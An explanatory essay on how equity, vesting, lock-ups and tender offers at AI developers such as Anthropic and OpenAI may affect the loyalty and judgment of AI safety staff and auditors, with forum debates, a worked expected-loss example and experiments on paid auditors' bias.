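# How pay and equity affect the loyalty and independence of AI safety staff and auditors

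## How AI developers pay safety staff, and what capture means

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to judge whether those models are safe. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, study how a model might escape human control, and advise managers on what to release. The companies pay them partly in cash and partly in equity, or ownership in the company. Both companies have grown so fast that many employees' equity is now worth far more than their salary.

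Equity can both help and harm the work of assessors, meaning anyone whose job includes judging whether a developer's models or conduct are safe. It gives good assessors a reason to stay, and a developer that keeps losing its experienced safety staff will probably judge its models badly. But it also makes assessors richer when the company does well, and they sometimes have to write things that could hurt the company. Some assessors are outside evaluators, who test a developer's models or review its claims without being its employees. An auditor is an outside evaluator that checks the developer against a stated standard and issues a formal conclusion. Many outside evaluators also receive money from developers, by other routes.

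### What a pay package contains

US employers must state the salaries of foreign workers they sponsor for H-1B visas. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* repeats figures that Business Insider took from these filings in 2025. OpenAI paid 29 technical staff $200,000 to $530,000 a year, and Anthropic paid 14 technical staff $300,000 to $690,000.

Equity usually comes in one of two forms. The first is the stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The holder can profit if the share later trades above that price, but if it never does, the option is worthless. Anthropic's early options have very low exercise prices. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which describes the company's stock market filing, those granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year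 averaged 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30.

Suppose a researcher joined early and received 10,000 options at 52 cents, an example that Mediafax (2026) also used. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price the researcher's gain on paper is

10,000 × ($83.00 − $0.52) = $824,800

before tax, and buying the shares costs $5,200. Each dollar on or off the share price moves the gain by $10,000.

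The other common form is the share grant, or restricted stock unit (RSU), which is a promise to give the employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even after a steep fall in the share price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), most of Anthropic's RSUs require the employee to work for four years and the company's registration for a public listing to take effect. The registration has now taken effect.

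Employees earn either kind of grant gradually, on a vesting schedule that sets when the equity becomes their own. Someone who leaves normally loses whatever has not yet vested. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a minimum period of work before anything vests. For example, the 2024 hiring grant of Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was 14 million options, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

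If the researcher's 10,000 options followed Rao's schedule, quitting after eleven months would leave the researcher with none of them. At twelve months, 2,500 options would vest at once, worth $206,200 at the listing price, and about 208 more would vest each month after that, worth some $17,200. Quitting after exactly two years would mean giving up 5,000 options, or $412,400. Those options might have looked like a modest bonus when the researcher signed the contract, but the rise in the share price has increased the cost of quitting without any change to the contract.

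### When staff can sell

Shares in a private company have no public market, so staff with vested equity can be rich on paper for years before they can spend any of it. Companies can help by arranging a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares, usually to outside investors but sometimes to the company itself. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A much larger offer followed in April 2026, covering about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports. People who sold in April became less dependent on the company's fortunes, but they received less than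 a third of the price at which it listed seven months later.

Former employees could take part in both sales. Employees who leave therefore normally keep their vested shares and may get a chance to sell them, although OpenAI for a time threatened to cancel the vested equity of people who left.

A stock market listing creates a public market for a company's shares, but it usually comes with a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set time. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US government investor guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*. Anthropic's is staggered. Eligible staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they can sell up to another 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results in early 2027. The seven founders must generally wait until late 2027, though they can sell up to 29%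 of their covered shares some months earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

After those two openings, most Anthropic staff will have to use a preset trading plan, a written instruction that fixes in advance how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. At other companies, such plans are mainly for top executives and some finance and legal staff, while ordinary employees trade in the weeks after quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Ordinary staff must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first sale, and directors and officers must wait 90 to 120 days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's fact sheet on *Rule 10b5-1*, which governs these plans. Mint reported that Anthropic is making many of its employees wait 60 days, and that they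 can set up a plan only during a five-day window each quarter. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, said one reason for the policy is that executives can speak more openly to staff about sensitive matters if nobody can trade on what they hear.

A safety researcher who discovers a serious, still secret flaw in a model may well hold information that would move the share price. The law forbids trading on it, and a preset trading plan gives legal protection only to someone who adopted it while unaware of such information. The researcher therefore has to keep the shares while deciding how strongly to word the report. A plan adopted earlier does not remove the conflict of interest, because someone whose plan will sell 2,000 shares on 1 March has a reason to prefer that bad news come out after that date.

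### The sums in late 2026

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer, The Wall Street Journal reported in an article carried by Mint. The sale valued the company at $500 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation*. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million. OpenAI had required staff to hold their shares for two years before selling, so this was the first chance to sell for many who joined after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that he holds equity worth about $30 billion, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he owns none.

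Anthropic's figures are more detailed because it had to file a prospectus. VCCircle reports that on 30 September 2026 holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested and $46 billion, or 39%, had not. Three months earlier the gains were $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, leaving 49% unvested. Staff would therefore keep a growing share of this wealth if they resigned. But the unvested options still average $8.7 million for each of about 5,300 employees, excluding any RSUs. Individual amounts vary enormously, since someone hired in 2022 may stand to lose many times the average and someone hired last summer very little.

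Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the wealth is distributed, and the published estimates come from models. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, and Sacra, which researches such companies, produced most of these estimates. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives Hill's figures from after the listing, and Omni's *Anthropics börsdebut gör hundratals anställda stormrika* reports that investors expect lower figures for the very largest fortunes.

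| Estimate from | Holding | People | Who and what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | over $1 million | about 5,100 | current staff, value of equity after the listing |
| Hill | over $10 million | about 2,800 | the same |
| Hill | over $100 million | nearly 600 | the same |
| Sacra | at least $1 million | about 2,800 | current and former staff, vested equity only, before tax, at a company value of $1.35 trillion |
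| Investors, via Omni | over $100 million | at least 400 | staff, expected value |

The number 2,800 appears twice with different meanings, so it is easy to misquote. Much of the gap between 5,100 and 2,800 millionaires probably exists because Sacra left out unvested equity, which matters a great deal in a company where most people are new. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million per employee. By Hill's numbers, the typical employee has far less, though still more than $10 million. For comparison, SpaceX's June 2026 listing reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 people out of 22,000.

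All these values depend on the share price, which has moved a lot. The stock closed its first day at $97.17. It fell below the $83 listing price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On 4 December it closed at $126.00, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The researcher with 10,000 options therefore held about $733,000 on paper at the low point and $1.25 million nine days later. The difference of more than half a million dollars is within the range of a full year's salary for technical staff in the visa filings, and 10,000 options is a small holding compared with Hill's estimates.

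### Pay for safety roles, and efforts to keep staff

None of these figures is specific to safety staff. Anthropic disclosed the total value of its employees' options without a breakdown by role, and the visa filings cover technical staff in general. But Anthropic has granted equity very widely. In a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, it promised that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation". Safety researchers there probably get terms at least as good.

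The value of an employee's equity also seems to depend more on when they joined than on their job. *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, in IBTimes UK, quotes Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, making this point about Anthropic. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff arrived after that. The longest-serving safety staff, whose opinion of a new model presumably carries the most weight, are likely to be among those who would gain the most money from its success.

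Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as a group of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, according to a report in Financial Express. Anthropic does not extend this principle to the board, where directors from outside the company will each receive $325,000 a year in stock on top of $100,000 in cash.

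Developers have also spent heavily to stop rivals from hiring their people away. In 2025 Meta offered packages of $300 million to some top researchers. OpenAI gave some staff one-time bonuses in August of that year, a few worth millions of dollars. Two months later it raised the cap on individual share sales from $10 million to $30 million. OpenAI attributed the higher cap to demand from investors, but the old one had frustrated senior researchers who wanted to sell more.

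These measures have different effects on an assessor. A bonus that the employee must stay to collect makes leaving more expensive. A tender offer lets employees sell shares for cash, so they have less to lose from bad news about the company and can more easily afford to quit, though they may wait if they expect another sale next year. A shorter vesting cliff would help a new safety researcher who discovers within months that the job is not what the company promised, because they could leave without losing all their equity.

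### Retention, conflict of interest and capture

People who worry about the pay of safety staff often confuse retention, conflict of interest and capture by payment, though each can occur without the other two. Retention means that the pay keeps someone in the job. A conflict of interest exists when an assessor personally gains or loses depending on the assessment's result. Capture by payment occurs when the firm's money causes a lasting change in an assessor's judgment, effort or willingness to speak out, in the firm's interest.

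Retention alone means that pay keeps an assessor in the job without changing what they report. For example, a developer might promise an assessor $500,000 in cash after three years, regardless of the share price or the assessor's findings, and be unable to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. The assessor, who would otherwise have left after one year, stays for the money and keeps writing reports as blunt as before.

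Unvested equity gives employees a financial reason both to stay in the job and to protect the share price. A lock-up on vested shares gives them only the second reason, because they keep the shares if they resign. Suppose a safety employee holds $2 million of fully vested shares that they cannot sell yet because of a lock-up. They find a dangerous flaw and recommend a delay that may lower the share price by a tenth, which would lose them $200,000. The employee has a clear conflict of interest but has recommended the delay despite it.

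Capture can also happen without the other two. A third assessor spent five years at the developer, grew rich, sold every share and left to work at a university. Asked to review the developer's latest safety claims, this assessor skips tests that might embarrass the company and gives it the benefit of every doubt, out of gratitude and a habit of mind that the money helped form. The assessor has no stake left to disclose, and a rule requiring assessors to sell their shares would come too late to prevent the capture.

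A conflict of interest can also favour a strict verdict. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on 30 November, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in training the next large model for safety reasons. The delay may have contributed little, because there was other good news that day, including the company's entry into major stock indexes. But a shareholder who expects investors to reward caution has a financial reason to recommend it.

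Charitable pledges further complicate the definition of capture. Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three shares for each one pledged. An assessor who pledges $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity. The assessor no longer gains personally if those shares rise, but may care more about the causes than about personal wealth, and so still want the price to rise. Pledging also brings influence inside the company. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of employee voting shares goes almost entirely to staff in proportion to what they have pledged.

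Outsiders can learn about retention from the dates when people join and leave, and about conflicts of interest from contracts and disclosures. Benson, whose firm trades in such shares, says that Anthropic has lost very few employees because they understood what they would give up by leaving. His statement is evidence of retention, but it doesn't show what the people who stayed have written in their reports. To show capture, someone would have to compare an assessor's work with what the same person would have concluded without the money. A favourable report is not enough, since many people join a developer's safety team because they already believe the company is careful, and they might have written the same report unpaid.

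## The arguments for and against paying safety staff in equity

The debate over how to pay safety staff has relied mainly on argument, much of it posted on online forums where AI safety researchers, including employees of AI developers, reply to one another.

### The case for cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that developers pay cash rather than equity to the people who assess those dangers. The equity they now receive would probably lose value if their company stopped building and releasing models, so they stand to lose large sums if they do their job and raise an alarm. Scholl called this a basic failure. Even if making AI safe turns out to be easy, developers still have to get simple things right, and they could remove this conflict by changing how they pay a small group of people.

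Some readers doubted that developers could afford to replace safety staff's equity with cash. One estimated that a mid-level researcher earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand researchers would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff assess risks. Replacing the equity of 50 assessors on the same terms would cost about $28 million a year. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, or about $35 billion in total, so the replacement would cost less than a thousandth of its revenue. Matching the equity's current value in cash would cost far more. At the average of $8.7 million in unvested options per employee, the total for 50 assessors would be $435 million, which is still only a little over 1% of one year's revenue.

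A company that paid assessors differently would have to decide who counts as an assessor, which is difficult. People would hesitate to join the safety team if it meant giving up future equity. The policy would also leave out the people who make the final decision. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes UK, and although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, the pledges are not binding. An assessor paid in cash could write an independent report, but the executives who receive it could still have billions of dollars at stake. For this reason, one of Scholl's readers wanted to take equity away from all technical and policy staff, but admitted that this might cost too much.

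### Whether a warning should cost something

The best argument for equity came from a reader who ended up agreeing with Scholl. If a safety lead with millions of dollars in company shares asks the board to postpone a release, the directors know that the lead will lose money from the delay, so they have reason to think the request is sincere. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that persuades because people would be unlikely to accept the loss unless they believed the message.

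When assessors stand to lose money by giving a warning, their warnings are more believable but rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous flaw. An assessor on cash pay is cautious and flags roughly 90 of the dangerous models and 270 of the 900 harmless ones, so 25% of the warnings are right. An assessor with a lot of equity warns only when fairly sure and flags roughly 70 of the dangerous models and 45 of the harmless ones, so 61% of the warnings are right.

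Which assessor does more good depends on how likely danger must be before managers postpone a release. If they postpone whenever the chance exceeds one in five, the cash-paid assessor gets 90 dangerous models stopped and the equity holder only 70, although the cash-paid assessor also causes 225 more needless delays. If they postpone only when the chance exceeds one in two, they ignore the cash-paid assessor and release all 100 dangerous models, while the equity holder still gets 70 stopped. The case for equity is therefore strongest in a company whose managers need strong evidence to postpone a release. Even there, the lack of a warning from the equity holder is weaker evidence of safety, because about 3.4% of the models the equity holder lets through are dangerous, compared with 1.6% for the cash-paid assessor.

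The same reader also argued that other employees may accept an expensive decision more readily from someone they regard as an ordinary colleague with the same stake in the company. In the reader's view, a separate pay scheme may lead colleagues to see assessors as representatives of an outside AI safety movement, and assessors may come to see themselves that way too.

Another reader thought this was backwards. An assessor should estimate the risk as objectively as possible, and the company should then take the steps it had set in advance for that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal the assessor seems, or on how much they lost personally by giving the warning, its risk management is already broken. The reader who had raised the arguments for equity agreed, but did not expect developers to have working systems of this kind, and added that the right response is difficult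 to decide in advance.

The costly signal is therefore a substitute for a sound process, and probably a poor one. A company that won't follow its own risk thresholds may not respond to a colleague's financial sacrifice either. The company would also be relying on assessors to make that sacrifice each time, with no record of those who decided against it.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted Anthropic equity

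The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice in late 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic might play an important role in such a disaster. He also recognised that holding equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's business. As a safeguard, he arranged his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

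Scholl asked in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl considered it a basic precaution that someone in such a job should not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that further training is unsafe.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and could do harm in two ways. Equity might bias his beliefs about a model's safety, and even a shareholder who saw the facts clearly might put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He wrote that refusing the equity would largely, but not completely, solve both problems, because an employee can also stay quiet to protect a cash salary. Refusing it would also show outsiders that this particular bias was absent.

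On the other side, the equity was worth enough that he did not want to turn it down casually, and he could give much of the money away. He thought that many people with similar altruistic values should be glad that some Anthropic staff had taken equity, depending on how much they donate and to what. He also openly acknowledged the private benefits, including security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family. He was unsure what general rule would be best to promote. He planned to take the equity for now, keep discussing it, and sell it or give it up later if he changed his mind.

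The argument that staff will donate their equity is a weaker defence against bias than it looks, because donors also want the shares to do well. An Anthropic employee in the discussion, who had legally pledged half of their equity to charity, said that giving up their own shares would hardly change this. The employee would still have 99% of the same altruistic reason to want the company to succeed, because colleagues would donate vastly larger sums to similar causes. If that is right, paying assessors in cash removes their private stake but leaves a charitable one, which may feel much more respectable.

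This employee did not think that equity affected their decisions much. They could hardly remember thinking about it when they argued inside the company for commercially costly measures, and said that if money motivated them, they would put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought that friends, colleagues and a stable high-status job distorted their thinking far more, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco had ten times the effect. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. Friends and colleagues may well distort thinking more than equity does, but that is a reason to address social pressure as well, and a company can change its pay policy much more easily than its employees' friendships.

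The discussion also distinguished between the effects of costly warnings inside and outside the company. A shareholder who calls for a delay can tell colleagues that they will all lose money together. But many outsiders already believe that developers talk about extinction because it is good for business. They can't easily tell what would help or hurt the company, so an assessor with no shares is more likely to convince them.

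### Four questions about pay policy

Carlsmith separated four questions that people tend to run together:

- Should AI developers pay all their employees in cash, so that nobody holds equity?
- If not, should they at least pay safety staff in cash, at a level comparable with what other staff receive?
- If they do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than other staff?
- If companies change nothing, should people expect safety staff to volunteer for very large pay cuts by refusing their equity?

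Scholl proposes paying safety staff a comparable amount in cash instead of equity. The common objection that this would drive good people away applies only if their total pay falls. Carlsmith was concerned about researchers who care somewhat about safety and also care about money, a group that he thinks includes many strong researchers and is probably growing. If two thirds of the $850,000 package in the earlier estimate were equity, a safety researcher who refused the equity would keep about $283,000, and could triple that by moving to a team that makes models more powerful. Some would stay, and their judgment might be unusually hard to influence with money. But removing equity without replacing it would also favour people who were already rich, and the safety team could lose some of its best technical staff to the projects it is supposed to check.

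"Comparable" cash pay is also hard to define when a share price rises as fast as Anthropic's. An assessor who accepted a fair cash equivalent in 2024 would since have seen colleagues with equity become many times richer. The offer would still have been fair when it was made, because the shares could have become worthless. But a company that wanted to keep such assessors would need to consider what happens to the cash scheme after a boom, and the assessors would need to be unusually willing to accept the gap in wealth without envy.

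### Four ways equity could affect an assessment

Equity could bias a safety assessment in at least four ways, and changing the pay package to prevent one may not prevent the others.

Safety staff paid in equity may fear losing their unvested shares, because an assessor who annoys senior managers may lose the job and the shares with it. This fear mostly affects what people are willing to say, and they may know that they are holding back. It does not depend on the share price falling, and it would be just as strong if the company owed them a large cash bonus on the same schedule.

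Assessors who hold equity also lose money directly if their assessment lowers the share price. This applies to vested shares too, even after the assessor leaves. It matters most for people with influence, such as the head of a safety team, who might be able to move the price. A junior tester whose report changes nothing has little to lose in this way. Carlsmith made a similar distinction. He already held shares in AI-related companies, but working at a developer would give him a more direct effect on the trade-off between safety and the value of that company's equity.

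A third is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true without noticing that they wanted it. Suppose a company's rule is to delay any model with more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm. An unbiased reading of the tests would put the risk at 6%, but the assessor gives a little more weight to the reassuring results and arrives at 4.5%. The company then releases a model that it should have delayed under its own rule, even though nobody lied. One commenter thought that a person swayed by equity was wrong for the job anyway. Scholl replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious when humanity's survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is this ambiguous. Psychologists and economists have tested this kind of bias in the laboratory.

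In theory, this optimism can spread between colleagues. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model of organisations whose members enjoy or dread the future they expect, and so are tempted to misread or forget bad news. In this model, denial is contagious when it harms others, because people whose colleagues ignore a danger have worse prospects and so find the truth more painful to face. In a hierarchy, subordinates also take their realism or denial from their leaders. The model does not show that anyone at an AI developer behaves like this, but it suggests a limit to Scholl's proposal. An assessor who is paid in cash but works among shareholders, under a chief executive who also owns shares, might still pick up their optimism.

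The last channel is selection, which acts before an assessor has judged anything. If a developer offers the same grant of shares to two equally good researchers, the one who expects the company to flourish will value it more and is more likely to accept. People who think that governments will soon have to halt AI development, or that the company's models are heading for disaster, will value the offer much less. A developer could therefore end up with a sincerely optimistic safety team without pressuring anyone. Paying in cash would make the job relatively more attractive to pessimists.

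As the shares become more valuable, the job also attracts more people who mainly want the money. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but former employees and others familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, relays reports that Dario Amodei worries about how such large sums affect employees' commitment to the mission, and that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy. Fore also reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000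 on coaching for the hiring process, and a well-coached applicant can presumably work out which answer the company prefers.

### Wealth that makes it easier to leave

Wealth could also have the opposite effect. Someone with $5 million in the bank does not need the next pay cheque, can pay a lawyer, and can spend two years looking for other work. If assessors keep quiet mostly because they fear losing their income, wealth should make them bolder. Carlsmith counted this freedom among his reasons for taking the equity. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the new millionaires would leave.

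Equity can make staff financially free to quit only if it is both vested and saleable. For example, a safety lead with $10 million of vested Anthropic shares could have sold $1 million of them on the first day of trading and could sell another $3.5 million in early 2027, if the staff selling limits apply to that holding and the price holds steady. That would be enough to live on for many years. Until the shares can be sold, the lead might struggle to cover a mortgage after quitting, despite being a multimillionaire.

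A tender offer could help test the two views because it leaves unvested shares as they were. If people stay and keep quiet because of their unvested equity, the offer should change little. If they do so because they need an income, resignations and open criticism should increase soon after it. The criticism would be better evidence than the resignations, since some people will leave after a windfall just to retire.

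### A worked example

A simple calculation can show which parts of a pay package matter most. Suppose a safety lead holds $10 million of vested shares and $6 million of unvested ones. The split is close to the one that The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports for Anthropic's employee options. The lead is deciding whether to recommend that the company delay a new model. Managers have a 30% chance of accepting the recommendation, and if they accept it, the share price will fall by 5%. The expected loss on the shares is

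0.30 × 0.05 × $16,000,000 = $240,000

The recommendation also carries a 5% risk that the company dismisses the lead, who would then lose the unvested shares:

0.05 × $6,000,000 = $300,000

The total expected loss is $540,000. Resigning in protest would cost the full $6 million, about eleven times as much, so a lead who is thinking of the money will prefer to argue from inside the company.

A colleague who earns $1 million a year in cash, owns no shares and faces the same 5% risk of dismissal would have an expected loss of $50,000 (5% of $1 million) if finding an equally good job took a year. That salary is somewhat more than the base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 that Fore found Anthropic advertising for staff software engineers. The lead's own salary would add a similar amount to the lead's expected loss, but because of the equity, the lead would still expect to lose more than ten times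 as much as the colleague by making the same recommendation.

Much of this difference comes from the lead's far larger package. If the company had instead paid the lead $10 million in cash and promised another $6 million in cash on the same vesting schedule, the lead would lose nothing through the share price but would still face the $300,000 expected loss from dismissal. Paying in cash removes less than half of the lead's expected loss in this example, unless the company also pays the money as it is earned or promises to pay it even if it dismisses the lead.

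The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected loss through share price | Expected loss through dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $240,000 | $300,000 | $540,000 |
| Lead has sold all vested shares | $90,000 | $300,000 | $390,000 |
| All $16 million has vested | $240,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Risk of dismissal is 20% | $240,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,440,000 |
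| Managers are certain to accept the delay | $800,000 | $300,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Delay lowers the price by 24% | $1,152,000 | $300,000 | $1,452,000 |
| Delay raises the price by 16% | gain of $768,000 | $300,000 | gain of $468,000 |
| $1 million a year in cash, no equity | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Selling every vested share removes almost two thirds of the lead's stake in the company but only 28% of the expected loss. The unvested shares account for most of the expected loss, despite being the smaller holding, because the lead would lose all of them if dismissed. This result depends heavily on the risk of dismissal, which is the number outsiders know least about. The true risk could be well under 1% if the company would find it very embarrassing to dismiss a safety lead for recommending caution. The company could still punish the lead less visibly, for example by granting fewer shares the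 following year.

There is some evidence for the assumed 5% fall in the share price. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* examined 101 firms that announced they would miss a promised launch date, and found that they lost 5.25% of their market value on average. But investors may have taken those announcements as a sign that the product was in trouble or the managers were disorganised, whereas a safety delay could mean that a model is more capable than anyone expected. The 16% rise in the table is how much Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week training delay, when there was other good news too. The 24% fall is the drop from the shares' first closing price to their low six days later. A 24% fall changes the lead's wealth by $3.8 million, sixteen times the $240,000 expected loss through the share price in the original example. Someone used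 to such swings may not give the smaller loss much thought.

### What the calculation leaves out

A fall in the share price costs the lead nothing if the price recovers before the lead sells. Many delays last only weeks, and the selling limits stop staff from selling most of their shares quickly anyway. The loss also matters less to richer people. For someone with $16 million, a $540,000 loss is 3.4% of the total, and it may hurt less than a $50,000 loss would hurt a colleague with a large mortgage and no savings.

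The example also ignores the money a delay could save shareholders, since a dangerous release could lead to lawsuits, a government ban or a loss of customers. If the delay would remove a 10% chance of an accident that halves the share price, it would save the lead an expected $800,000, exactly what an accepted delay costs. Equity therefore gives an assessor a good reason to care about accidents that would lower the share price, but not about harm to other people that doesn't affect it.

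The largest factor left out is the lead's own interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Recommending the delay costs the lead an expected $540,000 and has a 30% chance of being accepted, so it is worth doing if an accepted delay is worth at least $1.8 million to them. Suppose the lead would pay $20,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which values their life at $20 million. A completely selfish lead would then recommend the delay only if it lowered their own risk of death by at least nine percentage points, which few delays could plausibly do.

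But hardly anyone in these jobs is completely selfish. If the lead would give up one dollar per person to save the world's eight billion people, preventing human extinction is worth $8 billion to them, and they should recommend the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about one in 4,400. A lead who believes the delay would lower the risk by one in 1,000 should therefore recommend it, and is unlikely to trade safety for money knowingly. But wishful thinking about ambiguous test results could convince the same lead that the true figure is one in 10,000, which is too small to justify the delay, and nobody can measure such a risk accurately enough to prove them wrong.

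## Experiments on whether payment bends an assessor's judgment

If an assessor with a lot of equity is optimistic about a model, the equity may have caused the optimism, or the job may have attracted someone who was already optimistic. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning the type of pay at random, because the groups then differ on average only in how they are paid.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

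Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency can expect more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, which suggests that many auditors reported readings they had not taken.

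The researchers worked with the regulator to move about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers picked an auditor at random for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received their fee from a central fund. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call this a backcheck.
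- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for fine particles in the air, compared with 59% in the backchecks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, since a remarkably clean factory might attract attention.

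The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It did not end them, and auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the new system, so the improvement can't have come simply from more honest firms signing up.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where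 pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a factory was only slightly over.

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and some changes would probably fail alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would stay in demand even if a central fund paid them. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

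The experiment offers some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. Just when accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after one of their clients in that system had received a backcheck. Neither comparison was randomized, and both concern checking and rewarding accuracy. The experiment provides no separate evidence about central payment, the part most relevant to whether assessors should take a developer's money.

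Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at roughly $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Valuing a company for one side

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who presumably knew they were inventing readings, an AI assessor who talks themselves into a low estimate of risk is unaware of the bias and hard for others to catch. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working for one side changes what people believe as well as what they say.

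The researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their clients on its value, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the experimenter an estimate that the clients never saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that figure.

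The agents therefore had a reason to be objective in their private valuations, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

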